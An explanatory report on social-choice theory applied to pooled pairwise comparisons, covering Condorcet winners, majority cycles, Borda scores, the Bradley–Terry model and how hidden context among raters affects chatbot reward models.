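# Condorcet winners and majority cycles in pooled pairwise comparisons with hidden context

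## What do pooled comparisons record, and what is a Condorcet winner?

A pairwise comparison is a choice between two alternatives, such as two candidates, two brands of coffee, or two chatbot answers. To rank many alternatives, one can pool choices from many people into a table that records, for each pair, the share of choices each alternative received. Social choice theorists treat these choices as votes and study how a group can reach a decision from its members' preferences, while statisticians of paired comparisons treat them as measurements and look for scores that would explain them.

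A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other one head to head, which makes it an obvious choice for first place. It is named after the French mathematician and philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet (1743–1794). Some tables have no Condorcet winner, and when there is one, the most common way of turning comparisons into scores can still rank it second or lower. Both can happen when the people who made the comparisons want different things and the table does not show who wanted what.

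### Why people compare two things at a time

One argument for comparing candidates in pairs comes from elections. In *On elections by ballot* (1784), Jean-Charles de Borda imagined 21 electors choosing among three candidates. Eight vote for A, seven for B and six for C, so A wins an ordinary election. But all 13 who voted for B or C put A last, so A would lose to either of them by 13 votes to 8. A ballot with one name on it doesn't record how the voter would choose between the other two candidates. Borda proposed either asking every elector for a full ranking or holding a separate election for each pair. He preferred rankings on practical grounds, because they already contain the result for every pair and the number of pairs grows fast, reaching 45 with ten candidates.

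Food tasting gave a different reason to compare items in pairs. Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, described problems with asking tasters to mark samples on a scale. Some tasters use the whole scale and others only a small part of it, and the gap between two samples can shrink when a better third sample is added. He quoted two food researchers who called such a scale a "rubber yardstick". Choosing between two samples requires no scale and tires the palate less than tasting a long series of them. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, cited a bibliography of about 400 works, with food, marketing research and sport as the main uses.

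Chatbot developers collect comparisons because nobody can fully define a good answer, but people are much better at recognising one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. The developers then train a "reward model", which gives every answer a single score, to predict those picks. They adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers more often. On public chatbot leaderboards, visitors vote between two answers side by side, and the operator turns the votes into a ranking of chatbots.

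### What the record leaves out

The pooled record of a comparison holds the two alternatives and the choice, but not who chose or by what standard. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects the choice but is missing from the data *hidden context*. Their example is a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its users whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from poor families. If 80 per cent of the users come from richer families and would rather read about something else, the company sees one alternative winning 80 per cent of the time. It cannot tell from the data that the other 20 per cent of users depended on the information.

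Their formal model needs only one addition to the standard picture. Normally an alternative a has a utility u(a), a number for how much the chooser values it. Siththaranjan and colleagues write u(a,z) instead, where z stands for the hidden context. In context z the person picks whichever alternative has the higher utility. Let O(a,b,z) be 1 if that is a, 0 if it is b, and ½ if the two are equal. The pooled win rate is the average of these outcomes, with each context weighted by how often it occurs:

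p(a,b) = Σ Pr(z) × O(a,b,z), summed over all contexts z.

Since every comparison has one winner, or half a win for each side, p(a,b) + p(b,a) = 1.

This average depends only on which utility is higher, not on how large the difference is, so someone who slightly prefers a counts as much as someone who strongly prefers b. The formula also assumes the same mix of contexts behind every pair, which may not be true of real data.

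The letter z can stand for several things, most obviously the person making the comparison. Bradley describes an experiment from 1952 in which he and the statistician Milton Terry had two judges compare roast pork from pigs on three diets, with each judge comparing each pair five times. One judge chose the first diet in 1 of its 10 comparisons, and the other chose it in 7 of 10. When the judges' results are pooled, the three diets win 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, which is too close to even for a statistical test to find any difference between them. Bradley and Terry had kept the two judges' results separate, so they could also test for disagreement between the judges, and that test did find it.

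Hidden context can also be the criterion raters use to judge answers. A dataset from the AI company Anthropic contains comparisons in which raters chose the more helpful and honest answer, and others in which they chose the less harmful one. If someone merges the two halves without labeling them, the same rater could prefer a to b in one comparison and b to a in another without being inconsistent. Hidden context can also include circumstances that the chooser knows but the data omit, such as the day of the week or the month of the year.

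The remaining source is noise, which arises when people misjudge or decide on a whim. Siththaranjan and colleagues represent it by letting z be a random error that shifts the utility of each alternative and is drawn anew for each comparison. Suppose everybody values a one unit more than b, and each valuation carries an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one unit. Then a wins about 76 per cent of the comparisons, so p(a,b) is about 0.76. Everyone in this population would be content with a, but p(a,b) would also be 0.76 in a population where 76 per cent firmly prefer a and the other 24 per cent firmly prefer b.

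### A population of three groups

The example used from here on has three alternatives, a, b and c, and a population of three groups. A group is a set of people who share one utility function, and the data do not record who belongs to which group. Everyone always chooses the alternative they prefer. The first group, 60 per cent of people, holds a ≻ b ≻ c, where ≻ means "is better than". The second, 30 per cent, holds b ≻ c ≻ a, and the third, 10 per cent, holds c ≻ b ≻ a. Each group chooses as follows.

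| Share of people | Ranking | a against b | a against c | b against c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | a ≻ b ≻ c | a | a | b |
| 30% | b ≻ c ≻ a | b | c | b |
| 10% | c ≻ b ≻ a | b | c | c |

Between a and b, the largest group chooses a, and the other two, which both rank a last, choose b, so p(a,b) = 0.6. The groups split the same way between a and c, so p(a,c) = 0.6. Between b and c, the two larger groups choose b, so p(b,c) = 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. Subtracting each figure from 1 gives the other alternative's win rate. Each entry in the resulting pairwise matrix shows how often the row's alternative beats the column's.

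| | against a | against b | against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| b | 0.4 | – | 0.9 |
| c | 0.4 | 0.1 | – |

An analyst sees only this matrix. The majority margin of one alternative over another is its win rate minus the other's. The margins here are 0.2 for a over b, 0.2 for a over c, and 0.8 for b over c.

A Condorcet winner is an alternative whose win rate against every other alternative is above one half. Here, alternative a is the Condorcet winner. A population can have at most one, because two would each have to beat the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* uses a looser definition, which also admits an alternative that ties with some of its rivals. This report uses the strict definition. The Condorcet criterion requires a ranking rule to put the Condorcet winner first whenever there is one.

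In this population a is also a majority favourite, meaning that more than half of the people rank it first. If people choose without noise, a majority favourite is a Condorcet winner, because the people who rank it first form a majority in every comparison. A Condorcet winner need not be a majority favourite, however. Barnett (2021), in *The French Connection*, translates an example of Condorcet's with 60 voters, of whom 23 put A first, 19 put B first and only 18 put C first. C still beats A by 37 votes to 23 and B by 41 to 19, because everyone who does not put C first puts it second.

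An analyst also cannot always tell from the matrix whether a Condorcet winner is a majority favourite. Suppose that 50 per cent of people held a ≻ b ≻ c, 30 per cent b ≻ c ≻ a, 10 per cent b ≻ a ≻ c, and 10 per cent c ≻ a ≻ b. The three win rates would again be 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, but only half of the people would rank a first, which is not a majority. If choices are noiseless and the same mix of people is behind every pair, an analyst can identify the Condorcet winner from pooled comparisons, but not how many people rank it first.

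### Borda's score

The Borda score of an alternative is its average win rate against the others. For a it is (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6, for b it is (0.4 + 0.9)/2 = 0.65, and for c it is (0.4 + 0.1)/2 = 0.25. So b has a higher Borda score than a, the Condorcet winner, because b wins 0.4 of its comparisons with a and 0.9 of its comparisons with c.

Most people know Borda's method as a system of points. With three alternatives, a first place earns two points, a second place one, and a third place none. Per hundred people, that makes 120 points for a, 130 for b and 50 for c. Borda proved that counting points is equivalent to counting pairwise votes, because an alternative earns one point from a voter for each rival the voter ranks below it, and it gets that voter's vote against each of those rivals. Dividing the points by 200 (100 people times two opponents) gives average scores of 0.6, 0.65 and 0.25.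 Siththaranjan and colleagues also include a tie of each alternative with itself in the average, which changes the scores to 0.57, 0.60 and 0.33 but keeps the alternatives in the same order.

Both ideas have medieval forerunners, but their modern history begins in Paris in July 1784, when Condorcet announced a book on voting to the Academy of Sciences and Borda read his memoir there a week later. In the book, published in 1785, Condorcet objected to Borda's method with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* reproduces. Among 81 voters, A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, but Borda's points put B first. Brian (2008), in *Condorcet and Borda in 1784. Misfits and Documents*, found no evidence of an actual scientific exchange between the two men, who belonged to rival camps in the Academy and are often said to have had a dispute.

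### The Bradley–Terry model

People who work with large sets of comparisons usually fit a model, most often the Bradley–Terry model, rather than compute Borda scores by hand. The model gives each alternative a score s and sets the chance that a beats b to a logistic function of the difference in their scores, 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d = s(a) − s(b). Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of one point gives a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives 88 per cent. An equivalent form gives each alternative a positive "worth" w, whose logarithm is the score, and sets the chance at w(a)/(w(a) + w(b)). Ernst Zermelo proposed the model for chess tournaments in 1929, and Bradley and Terry arrived at it in 1952.

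An analyst fits the model by maximum likelihood, which means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Any set of scores implies a probability for each recorded choice, and the product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole record. A computer adjusts the scores to maximize this product. At the maximum, each alternative's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

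Bradley works through a taste test of four versions of one product, which won 66, 205, 56 and 45 of the 372 comparisons. The calculation starts from equal worths of 0.25 and settles at about 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. These worths reproduce the four totals almost exactly, but not the results for every pair. The model predicts that the second version would beat the first about 116 times in 140, slightly more than the actual 112. Bradley found that the model usually fits data on food and consumer goods well. Where it did not, one of the products often had a characteristic that the others lacked, which may have swayed the judges whenever that product was in the pair.

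Reward models for chatbots are fitted with the same likelihood, but a neural network computes the score from the text of the prompt and answer, so the model can also score answers that nobody has compared. Halpern and colleagues point out that this fitting method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common judgement.

The model describes the 45 pairwise win rates among ten alternatives with ten scores, of which only the differences matter. If everyone shares the same values and errs in the way the model assumes, the scores can reproduce all the win rates. If the data come from several groups with different values, there may be no set of scores that does so, and the fitted scores then only approximate the win rates.

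### No winner, or a winner in the wrong place

A ranking can therefore fail to put a Condorcet winner first in two ways. The first is that the matrix may not have one. If there are no exact ties, some majorities must then form a cycle, as when a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. In that case the Condorcet criterion does not determine which alternative should come first, and fitting the scores better cannot produce an alternative that beats all the others.

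In the other case, the matrix contains a Condorcet winner but the ranking puts another option above it. In the population of three groups, a beats both its rivals by 60 to 40, yet the Bradley–Terry fit and the Borda score both rank b first. The matrix identifies a as the Condorcet winner because every entry in its row exceeds one half, but a reader who sees only the fitted scores cannot tell that b would lose to a.

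## How do groups with consistent rankings produce a majority cycle?

In the population of three groups, a beats both its rivals, but in some other mixtures of rankings no alternative does. Suppose a third of people hold a ≻ b ≻ c (abc for short), a third hold b ≻ c ≻ a (bca), and a third hold c ≻ a ≻ b (cab), and that everyone still chooses without noise.

| Share of people | Ranking | a against b | b against c | c against a |
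|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | abc | a | b | a |
| 1/3 | bca | b | b | c |
| 1/3 | cab | a | c | c |
| Pooled | | a wins 2/3 | b wins 2/3 | c wins 2/3 |

Suppose three equal groups rank the alternatives abc, bca and cab, from best to worst. Then a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by two to one. This is the Condorcet paradox, which Condorcet described in his 1785 book. Nobody has circular preferences, but the majorities form a cycle because each consists of a different pair of groups: the abc and cab groups prefer a to b, the abc and bca groups prefer b to c, and the bca and cab groups prefer c to a. Whichever alternative an analyst ranks first, two thirds of the population prefer the same other alternative to it.

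A single rater who switches between judging by accuracy, brevity and tone, using each equally often, would produce the same matrix if the three criteria led to these three rankings.

The groups don't have to be equal in size. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a paper on training language models, uses the same three rankings with arbitrary population shares. Only the bca group prefers b to a, so p(a,b) is 1 minus that group's share. Similarly, p(b,c) is 1 minus the cab share, and p(c,a) is 1 minus the abc share. All three win rates exceed one half exactly when every group is smaller than half the population. For example, with 45 per cent abc, 30 per cent bca and 25 per cent cab, a beats b with 0.70, b beats c with 0.75, and c beats a with 0.55. If one group exceeds half the population, its ranking decides every comparison and the cycle disappears.

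### The condition for all six rankings

A real population may also contain people with the other three rankings: acb, bac and cba. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, give the exact condition for a cycle in terms of all six shares. Write [abc] for the share of people who hold abc, and so on. Each win rate is the sum of the three shares that favour it:

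p(a,b) = [abc] + [cab] + [acb]

p(b,c) = [abc] + [bca] + [bac]

p(c,a) = [bca] + [cab] + [cba]

If all three sums are above one half, a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. If all three are below one half, the cycle runs the other way. In every other case without ties, the majorities form a consistent ranking.

When the three lines are added, the shares of abc, bca and cab each appear twice, and the other three shares each appear once. Since all six shares sum to 1, the three win rates sum to 1 + [abc] + [bca] + [cab]. A cycle needs a total above 1.5, so more than half of the people must hold abc, bca or cab, which are rotations of one another.

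That alone isn't enough to produce a cycle. In a population of 60 per cent abc, 30 per cent bca and 10 per cent cba, the rotations abc and bca make up 90 per cent, and p(a,b) + p(b,c) + p(c,a) = 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.9, but there is no cycle because c loses to a. Changing the sizes of these three groups would not create a cycle either. The abc group puts a first and the other two put it last, so a must beat both rivals, lose to both or tie with both.

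### How large the majorities in a cycle can be

Anyone who prefers a to b and b to c must also prefer a to c, so a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three majority preferences in a cycle (a over b, b over c and c over a). Averaged over the population, the three win rates therefore sum to at most 2, and the smallest is at most two thirds. Three equal groups reach this limit exactly. No mixture of groups, however many, can produce a three-way cycle in which every majority is 70 per cent. One or two of the majorities can be that large if another is smaller, as in the example with 0.70, 0.75 and 0.55.

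The same argument applies to a cycle of k alternatives. A ranking can satisfy at most k − 1 of the k verdicts, so the win rates sum to at most k − 1, and the smallest is at most (k − 1)/k. A population divided equally among the k rotations of one ranking reaches this limit. The share of people who prefer each alternative to the next one in the cycle is then three quarters for four alternatives and nine tenths for ten.

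The limit depends on two assumptions: every choice follows from some consistent ranking, and the same mixture of rankings produces the choices for every pair. A person who weighs several criteria may violate the first. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2008) describes Bob, who is in a hurry but will wait a little longer for better food. He prefers a diner to fast food and a fancy restaurant to a diner, but prefers fast food to the fancy restaurant because that wait would be too long. If everyone chose as Bob does, the pooled choices would form a cycle with every win rate at 100 per cent.

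In *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, Makhijani and Ugander (2018) model such choices by giving each alternative three attributes. The alternative that is better on at least two of them wins. Suppose the attributes are (1, 3, −1) for a, (−1, 1, 3) for b and (3, −1, 1) for c. Then a is better than b on the first two attributes, b is better than c on the last two, and c is better than a on the first and third. They add noise to the attributes and prove that, if the gaps between attribute values are large enough, every win rate in the cycle can be as close to 1 as one likes. Pooling cannot be the cause of this cycle, because the Condorcet paradox occurs within each comparison, with attributes in place of voters. A three-way cycle whose true win rates are all above two thirds is therefore a sign that people are choosing inconsistently or that different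 people judged different pairs.

### McGarvey's theorem

With more alternatives, majorities can form several overlapping cycles. In 1953, David McGarvey proved that any combination of pairwise majority results can arise from a set of consistent rankings.

To make x beat y, the proof adds two voters. One ranks x first, y second, and then the other alternatives in any order. The second ranks those alternatives first, in reverse order, followed by x and then y. Both voters prefer x to y, but they disagree about every other pair, so their votes on those pairs cancel out. *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011) gives an example with four candidates, in which the rankings abcd and dcab add two votes for a over b and change no other margin. Repeating this for every pair gives the whole pattern.

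For the three-way cycle, the recipe uses two voters for each majority preference: abc and cab for a over b, bca and abc for b over c, and cab and bca for c over a. Each of the three rotations of abc is held by two of the six voters, which gives Condorcet's population of three equal groups.

McGarvey's recipe guarantees which alternative wins each pair, but only by two votes. It uses m(m − 1) voters for m alternatives, so with ten alternatives there are 90 voters and every majority is 46 to 44. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026) report in *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* that if a pattern without ties on at most seven alternatives contains a cycle, some population produces it with every majority at two thirds or more. By the earlier argument, the weakest majority can't be larger than that. They also report that some patterns with eight alternatives can't reach two thirds, and their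 weakest majority is at most 13/20. According to *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (2026), Gilboa asked in 1990 for the smallest pattern that can't reach two thirds and gave one with 54 alternatives. Shepardson and Tovey found one with eight in 2009.

### How many groups a cycle needs

The recipe also uses far more voters than necessary. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) summarises the improvements. Stearns showed in 1959 that at most m + 2 voters are needed, and later work showed that the number needed for every pattern grows in proportion to m/log m. If each voter represents a group, and all groups are the same size, a few groups can produce a wide range of patterns. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan report that three equal groups can produce every pattern without ties on up to seven alternatives, and show that five can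 do so on up to twelve. They also found patterns on 22 alternatives that five equal groups cannot produce.

If groups choose without noise, a majority cycle requires at least three of them. With two groups of different sizes, the majorities follow the larger group's ranking. With two groups of equal size, one alternative beats another only when both groups prefer it, and the two alternatives tie when the groups disagree. If both groups prefer a to b and b to c, they also both prefer a to c, so c cannot beat a.

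Noise changes this answer, though usually not for a single group. Cattelan (2012) notes in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that the Bradley–Terry model satisfies *strong stochastic transitivity*, which means that if a beats b and b beats c, then a beats c by at least the larger of those two margins. This holds because a's score lead over c is the sum of a's lead over b and b's lead over c. Makhijani and Ugander prove a weaker result for a wider class of models. If each alternative has one score, and independent noise with the same distribution is added to every score, the alternative with the higher score wins more than half the time, so no cycle can form.

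However, the noise must have the same distribution for every alternative. Makhijani and Ugander illustrate this with dice. Suppose that on a given day the value of a to a person is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, that of b is 1, 6 or 8, and that of c is 3, 5 or 7, all independently. Each alternative is worth 5 on average. But a is worth more than b in five of the nine possible combinations, and the same is true of b over c and c over a, so there is a cycle even though everyone has the same tastes. When the values are independent, the smallest win rate in a three-way cycle is at most about 0.618, below the general limit of two thirds.

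Two groups that each follow a Bradley–Terry model can also produce a cycle together, though neither could alone. Suppose 60 per cent of people have utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for a, b and c, and the other 40 per cent have utilities of 4, 2 and 0. The larger group prefers c to b to a, and the smaller group prefers the opposite order with gaps twice as wide. Applying the logistic function to each difference in utility gives each group's win rates.

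| Group | p(a,b) | p(b,c) | p(c,a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, utilities 0, 1, 2 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.881 |
| 40%, utilities 4, 2, 0 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.018 |
| Pooled | 0.514 | 0.514 | 0.536 |

When the two groups' choices are pooled, a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, because the logistic function flattens out as utility gaps grow. Between neighbouring alternatives such as a and b, people in the larger group choose their preferred alternative 73 per cent of the time, and people in the smaller group do so 88 per cent of the time. The smaller group is just consistent enough to win these comparisons despite its size. Between a and c, both groups' utility gaps are twice as wide. The larger group's consistency rises to 88 per cent, but the smaller group's rises only to 98 per cent because it can't exceed 100. The groups are now close enough in consistency that the larger one wins.

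Two groups can produce a majority cycle only if their sizes differ. Let d₁ be the utility of a minus the utility of b in one group, d₂ the same difference in the other, and F the logistic function. With equal sizes, the pooled probability of preferring a to b is p(a,b) = (F(d₁) + F(d₂))/2, which is above one half when F(d₁) > 1 − F(d₂). The logistic function is symmetric, so 1 − F(d₂) = F(−d₂). It is also increasing, so the condition becomes d₁ > −d₂, or d₁ + d₂ > 0. So a beats b exactly when the sum of the two groups' utilities is larger for a than for b. The majority preferences therefore follow the order of these sums and cannot form a cycle.

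In the example, the sums are 4 for a, 3 for b and 2 for c. With groups of equal size, the majorities would therefore follow the order a, b, c, and p(c,a) would fall to 0.449. The cycle appears only when the larger group is about 56 to 62 per cent of the population. Above that range, the majority agrees with the larger group in every comparison.

The argument from equal sizes doesn't extend to three groups. Suppose three equal groups hold Condorcet's rankings, with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for their first, second and third choices. All three alternatives then have the same total utility, but a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each with a win rate of about 0.527.

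### Conditions that rule out cycles

Any two majorities share at least one person, since each contains more than half of the population. Suppose people choose without noise, and a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. Somebody must belong to both the majority for a over b and the majority for b over c, and that person ranks them abc. In the same way, somebody must rank them bca, and somebody must rank them cab. A cycle therefore requires all three rotations of abc, and among them each alternative comes first once, second once and last once.

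The economist Amartya Sen's condition of *value restriction* rules this out. Among any three alternatives, there must be one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. At least one of the rotations is then missing in each direction, so a cycle cannot form. The condition depends only on which rankings occur, so it works for groups of any size. It is stronger than necessary, because a population that contains all three rotations may still have no cycle if one group is large enough.

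A more familiar condition applies when alternatives such as tax rates or thermostat settings lie along a line. Preferences are *single-peaked* if everyone has a favourite point on the line and likes alternatives less the further they are from it in either direction. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) point out in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* that somebody whose favourite income tax rate is 20 per cent would hardly have 70 per cent as a second choice and 40 per cent as a third. Single-peaked preferences rule out liking both outer alternatives better than the one between them, so nobody ranks the middle of any three alternatives last, and value restriction holds.

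Single-peaked preferences also make it easy to find the winner. If people are lined up by their favourites, the winner is the favourite of the person in the middle. It beats any alternative to its left because the middle person and everyone to the right prefer it, and the same argument works in the other direction. Duncan Black published this result, the median voter theorem, in 1948. The full majority ranking may still be one that nobody holds. Elkind and colleagues give an example with three voters who hold abcd, bcda and cbad. The majority ranking is bcad, which none of them holds.

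One can also line up the people instead of the alternatives. Their preferences are *single-crossing* if, for every pair of alternatives, everyone who prefers one is on the same side of everyone who prefers the other. Ordering people by income can produce such a line. For example, if a person prefers the higher of two tax rates, everyone poorer may prefer it too, because they gain more from redistribution. When preferences are single-crossing, a majority agrees with the middle person on every pair, because everyone on at least one side of that person shares their preference, and together they are more than half. The middle person's ranking is consistent, so the majorities can't form a cycle.

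Neither condition implies the other. The rankings abc, cab and cba are single-crossing in that order, but they cannot be single-peaked, because each alternative comes last in one of them. Both conditions are restrictive. Ten alternatives can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways, but only 512 of those rankings are single-peaked on a given line, and a single-crossing population can contain at most 46 different rankings. With an even number of voters, both conditions allow ties, but never a cycle of strict majorities.

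The population of 60 per cent abc, 30 per cent bca and 10 per cent cba satisfies both conditions. The rankings are single-peaked with the alternatives in the order a, b, c, and the groups are single-crossing in the order listed. The middle person belongs to the abc group, so the majority ranking is abc.

These guarantees assume that people choose without noise. In the two-group example with 60 and 40 per cent, the underlying rankings, cba and abc, are single-peaked and single-crossing, but the pooled majorities still form a cycle. With noise, a person can make choices that fit any of the six rankings, including the rotations that the conditions exclude. Knowing that everyone's preferences lie along one line therefore rules out a cycle only if people's errors are small enough.

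Cycles can also return when preferences have more than one dimension. Suppose a town has three possible sites for a library, with coordinates in kilometres of (0, 0) for a, (4, 0) for b and (2, 4) for c. Residents live in three equally large neighbourhoods and prefer nearer sites.

| Neighbourhood | Distance to a | Distance to b | Distance to c | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.0 km | 3.0 km | 4.1 km | abc |
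| (4, 2) | 4.5 km | 2.0 km | 2.8 km | bca |
| (1, 3) | 3.2 km | 4.2 km | 1.4 km | cab |

Everyone here follows the same simple rule, and the result is Condorcet's cycle. If the town stretched along a single road, the rule would make preferences single-peaked. On a map, no site lies between the other two, so each of the three can be somebody's last choice. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that if people can propose any point on the map, then in most cases no point beats all the others, and some series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other.

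The two coordinates can also be non-physical, such as the price and quality of a product or the length and tone of a chatbot's answer. When people care about both and want different combinations, there may be no line on which all their preferences are single-peaked. Several dimensions make cycles possible, but whether one occurs depends on how many people hold each ranking, and elections with cycles appear to be rare.

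### When a single score can reproduce the majorities

A ranking by score cannot contain a cycle, because if a has a higher score than b, and b a higher score than c, then a has a higher score than c. Liu and colleagues say that a score captures the majorities if, whenever one alternative beats another, it also has the higher score. They show that, when there are no exact ties, such a score exists if and only if the majorities contain no cycle.

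If there is no cycle, a score exists that agrees with every majority. We can start with any alternative and move to one that beats it, then to one that beats that one, and so on. Without a cycle, this path never returns to an earlier alternative, so it must end at one that nothing beats. We give that alternative the highest score, remove it, and repeat with the rest.

The theorem covers any formula for turning scores into win rates, including the Bradley–Terry model's. If there is a cycle, no reward model that gives each answer one score can agree with all the majorities, however large its neural network or training set. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to avoid a single score when people with different preferences evaluate AI systems.

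Liu and colleagues also prove that checking for three-way cycles is enough to detect any majority cycle. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, c beats d, and d beats a. If c beats a, then a, b and c form a three-way cycle. Otherwise a beats c, and a, c and d form one. Repeating this step shortens a longer cycle, one alternative at a time, until three are left. With ten alternatives, there are 120 sets of three to check.

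The shortcut requires that no two alternatives tie. Suppose four equal groups hold the rankings abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc. Then a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a, each with a win rate of three quarters. But a ties with c, and b ties with d, so no three of the alternatives form a cycle.

A Condorcet winner can exist even when other answers form a majority cycle. Liu and colleagues give an example with four answers. The first beats the second with a win rate of 0.51, the second beats the third with 0.51, and the third beats the first with 0.54. The fourth is the Condorcet winner because it beats the other three, with win rates of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51. A score can place the fourth answer first, but no score can agree with all six majorities, because the cycle prevents a consistent order among the other three.

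A fitted score can disagree with the majorities even when there is no cycle. In the population of 60 per cent abc, 30 per cent bca and 10 per cent cba, scores of 3 for a, 2 for b and 1 for c would agree with every majority, but the Bradley–Terry fit puts b first.

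## How can one fitted score place a Condorcet winner second?

In the population of three groups, the Bradley–Terry fit would still rank b above the Condorcet winner, a, even with more data. Maximum likelihood chooses the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, and those scores need not agree with as many majorities as possible. If every pair is compared equally often, the fitted scores rank the alternatives by their average win rates, which are their Borda scores.

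### Why the fit ranks alternatives by Borda score

Suppose there are n alternatives, and the fit can give each one any score. Take two of them, a and b, whose scores differ by d = s(a) − s(b). The model gives a a chance F(d) of winning, where F is the logistic function. Averaged over the comparisons of this pair, the logarithm of the likelihood is

p(a,b) × log F(d) + p(b,a) × log F(−d).

If s(a) rises slightly, this quantity changes at a rate of p(a,b) − F(d), which is the pooled win rate minus the predicted one. Raising a's score therefore improves the fit to this pair if the model predicts too few wins for a, and worsens it if the model predicts too many. At the best fit, no small change to s(a) can help, so the differences against all of a's opponents must add up to zero:

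Σ F(s(a) − s(b)) = Σ p(a,b), where both sums run over every alternative b other than a.

This is the first-order condition for s(a), and every alternative has one like it. Dividing both sides by n − 1 shows that a's predicted average win rate equals its Borda score. The model can overstate a's chances against one opponent and understate them against another, as long as the errors cancel.

Adding ½ to both sides, as if a had also tied with itself, and dividing by n turns the left side into f(s(a)), where f(t) is the average of F(t − s(b)) over all n alternatives b, including a. The added tie makes f the same function for every alternative, because without it each average would leave out a different alternative. Since F is increasing, so is f, and an alternative with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher fitted score.

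The logistic function makes the condition this simple. A normal curve would weight some errors more than others, so the ranking could differ from Borda's. Uneven numbers of comparisons can also change the ranking, because they give some opponents more weight in the averages.

If one alternative wins all its comparisons, raising its score always improves the fit, so no finite score is best. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid this by subtracting a small penalty proportional to the sum of the squared scores. The penalty adds another term that increases with s(a) to the left side of the condition, so the fitted scores still rank the alternatives by Borda score.

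Halpern and colleagues trace the equality of predicted and observed averages to Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments. Bradley and Terry found it independently, as did Lester Ford in 1957. These early authors assumed that the Bradley–Terry model had generated the win rates. In 2009, Lowell Anderson and three colleagues stated the link with Borda's ranking in roughly its present form, which does not need that assumption. Arun Rajkumar and Shivani Agarwal had related results in 2014. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the theorem for data with hidden context in 2023.

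### The fit to the three groups

In the population of three groups, b is only slightly ahead of a in both Borda score and fitted score. If we set a's fitted score to zero, b's is about 0.15 and c's is about −1.03. These scores imply the following win rates.

| Comparison | Pooled win rate | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| a against c | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| b against c | 0.90 | 0.76 |

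The predicted win rates for a add up to 1.2 and those for b add up to 1.3, matching the totals of their pooled win rates. Each of the three predictions is still wrong by about 0.14. With three alternatives, the errors must be equally large because each alternative has only two, which must cancel. The error for a against b is large enough to turn a's 60 per cent majority into a predicted defeat.

A different population could produce the same fitted scores. Suppose that 60 per cent of people ranked the options bac, 30 per cent acb and 10 per cent cba. Then a would win 0.3 of its comparisons with b and 0.9 of those with c, and b would win 0.6 of its comparisons with c. The totals for a, b and c are again 1.2, 1.3 and 0.5, but b is now the Condorcet winner and the first choice of a majority. An analyst who keeps only the scores cannot tell whether b beats a by 70 to 30 or loses by 40 to 60.

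In general, b overtakes a Condorcet winner a if b's total advantage over a against third alternatives exceeds a's majority margin over b. In the original population, a's margin over b is 0.2. Against c, b wins 0.9 of comparisons and a wins 0.6, so b's advantage is 0.3. If people compared only a and b, any sensible score would put a first, so the presence of c reverses the order.

A chatbot's training can magnify a score lead as small as 0.15. Halpern and colleagues give the formula for an idealised version of that training, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(βs), where s is the answer's score and β measures how strongly the training follows the scores. With β at 10, a chatbot that used to give answers a and b equally often would give b about four times as often as a, although 60 per cent of people prefer a.

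### How large a majority the fit can overlook

Borda's points provide a limit. With n alternatives, a first choice earns n − 1 points and a last choice none. Suppose that a share p of people prefer a to b. Each of them gives a at least one point more than b. Each of the others gives b at most n − 1 points more than a. Per person, a's lead over b is therefore at least

p − (1 − p)(n − 1) = np − (n − 1).

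This is positive when p exceeds (n − 1)/n, so a fit to evenly sampled pairs cannot reverse a majority larger than that. A majority favourite's win rate against every rival is at least the share of people who rank it first. It is therefore guaranteed to come first if that share exceeds (n − 1)/n, which is two thirds for three alternatives, 80 per cent for five and 90 per cent for ten. In the population of three groups, the 60 per cent who rank a first are too few to guarantee that it comes first.

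The threshold can't be lowered, because one arrangement of preferences reaches the limit. In that arrangement, everyone who ranks a first ranks b second, and everyone else ranks b first and a last. Each supporter of a then gives it the smallest possible lead over b, while each opponent gives b the largest possible lead over a.

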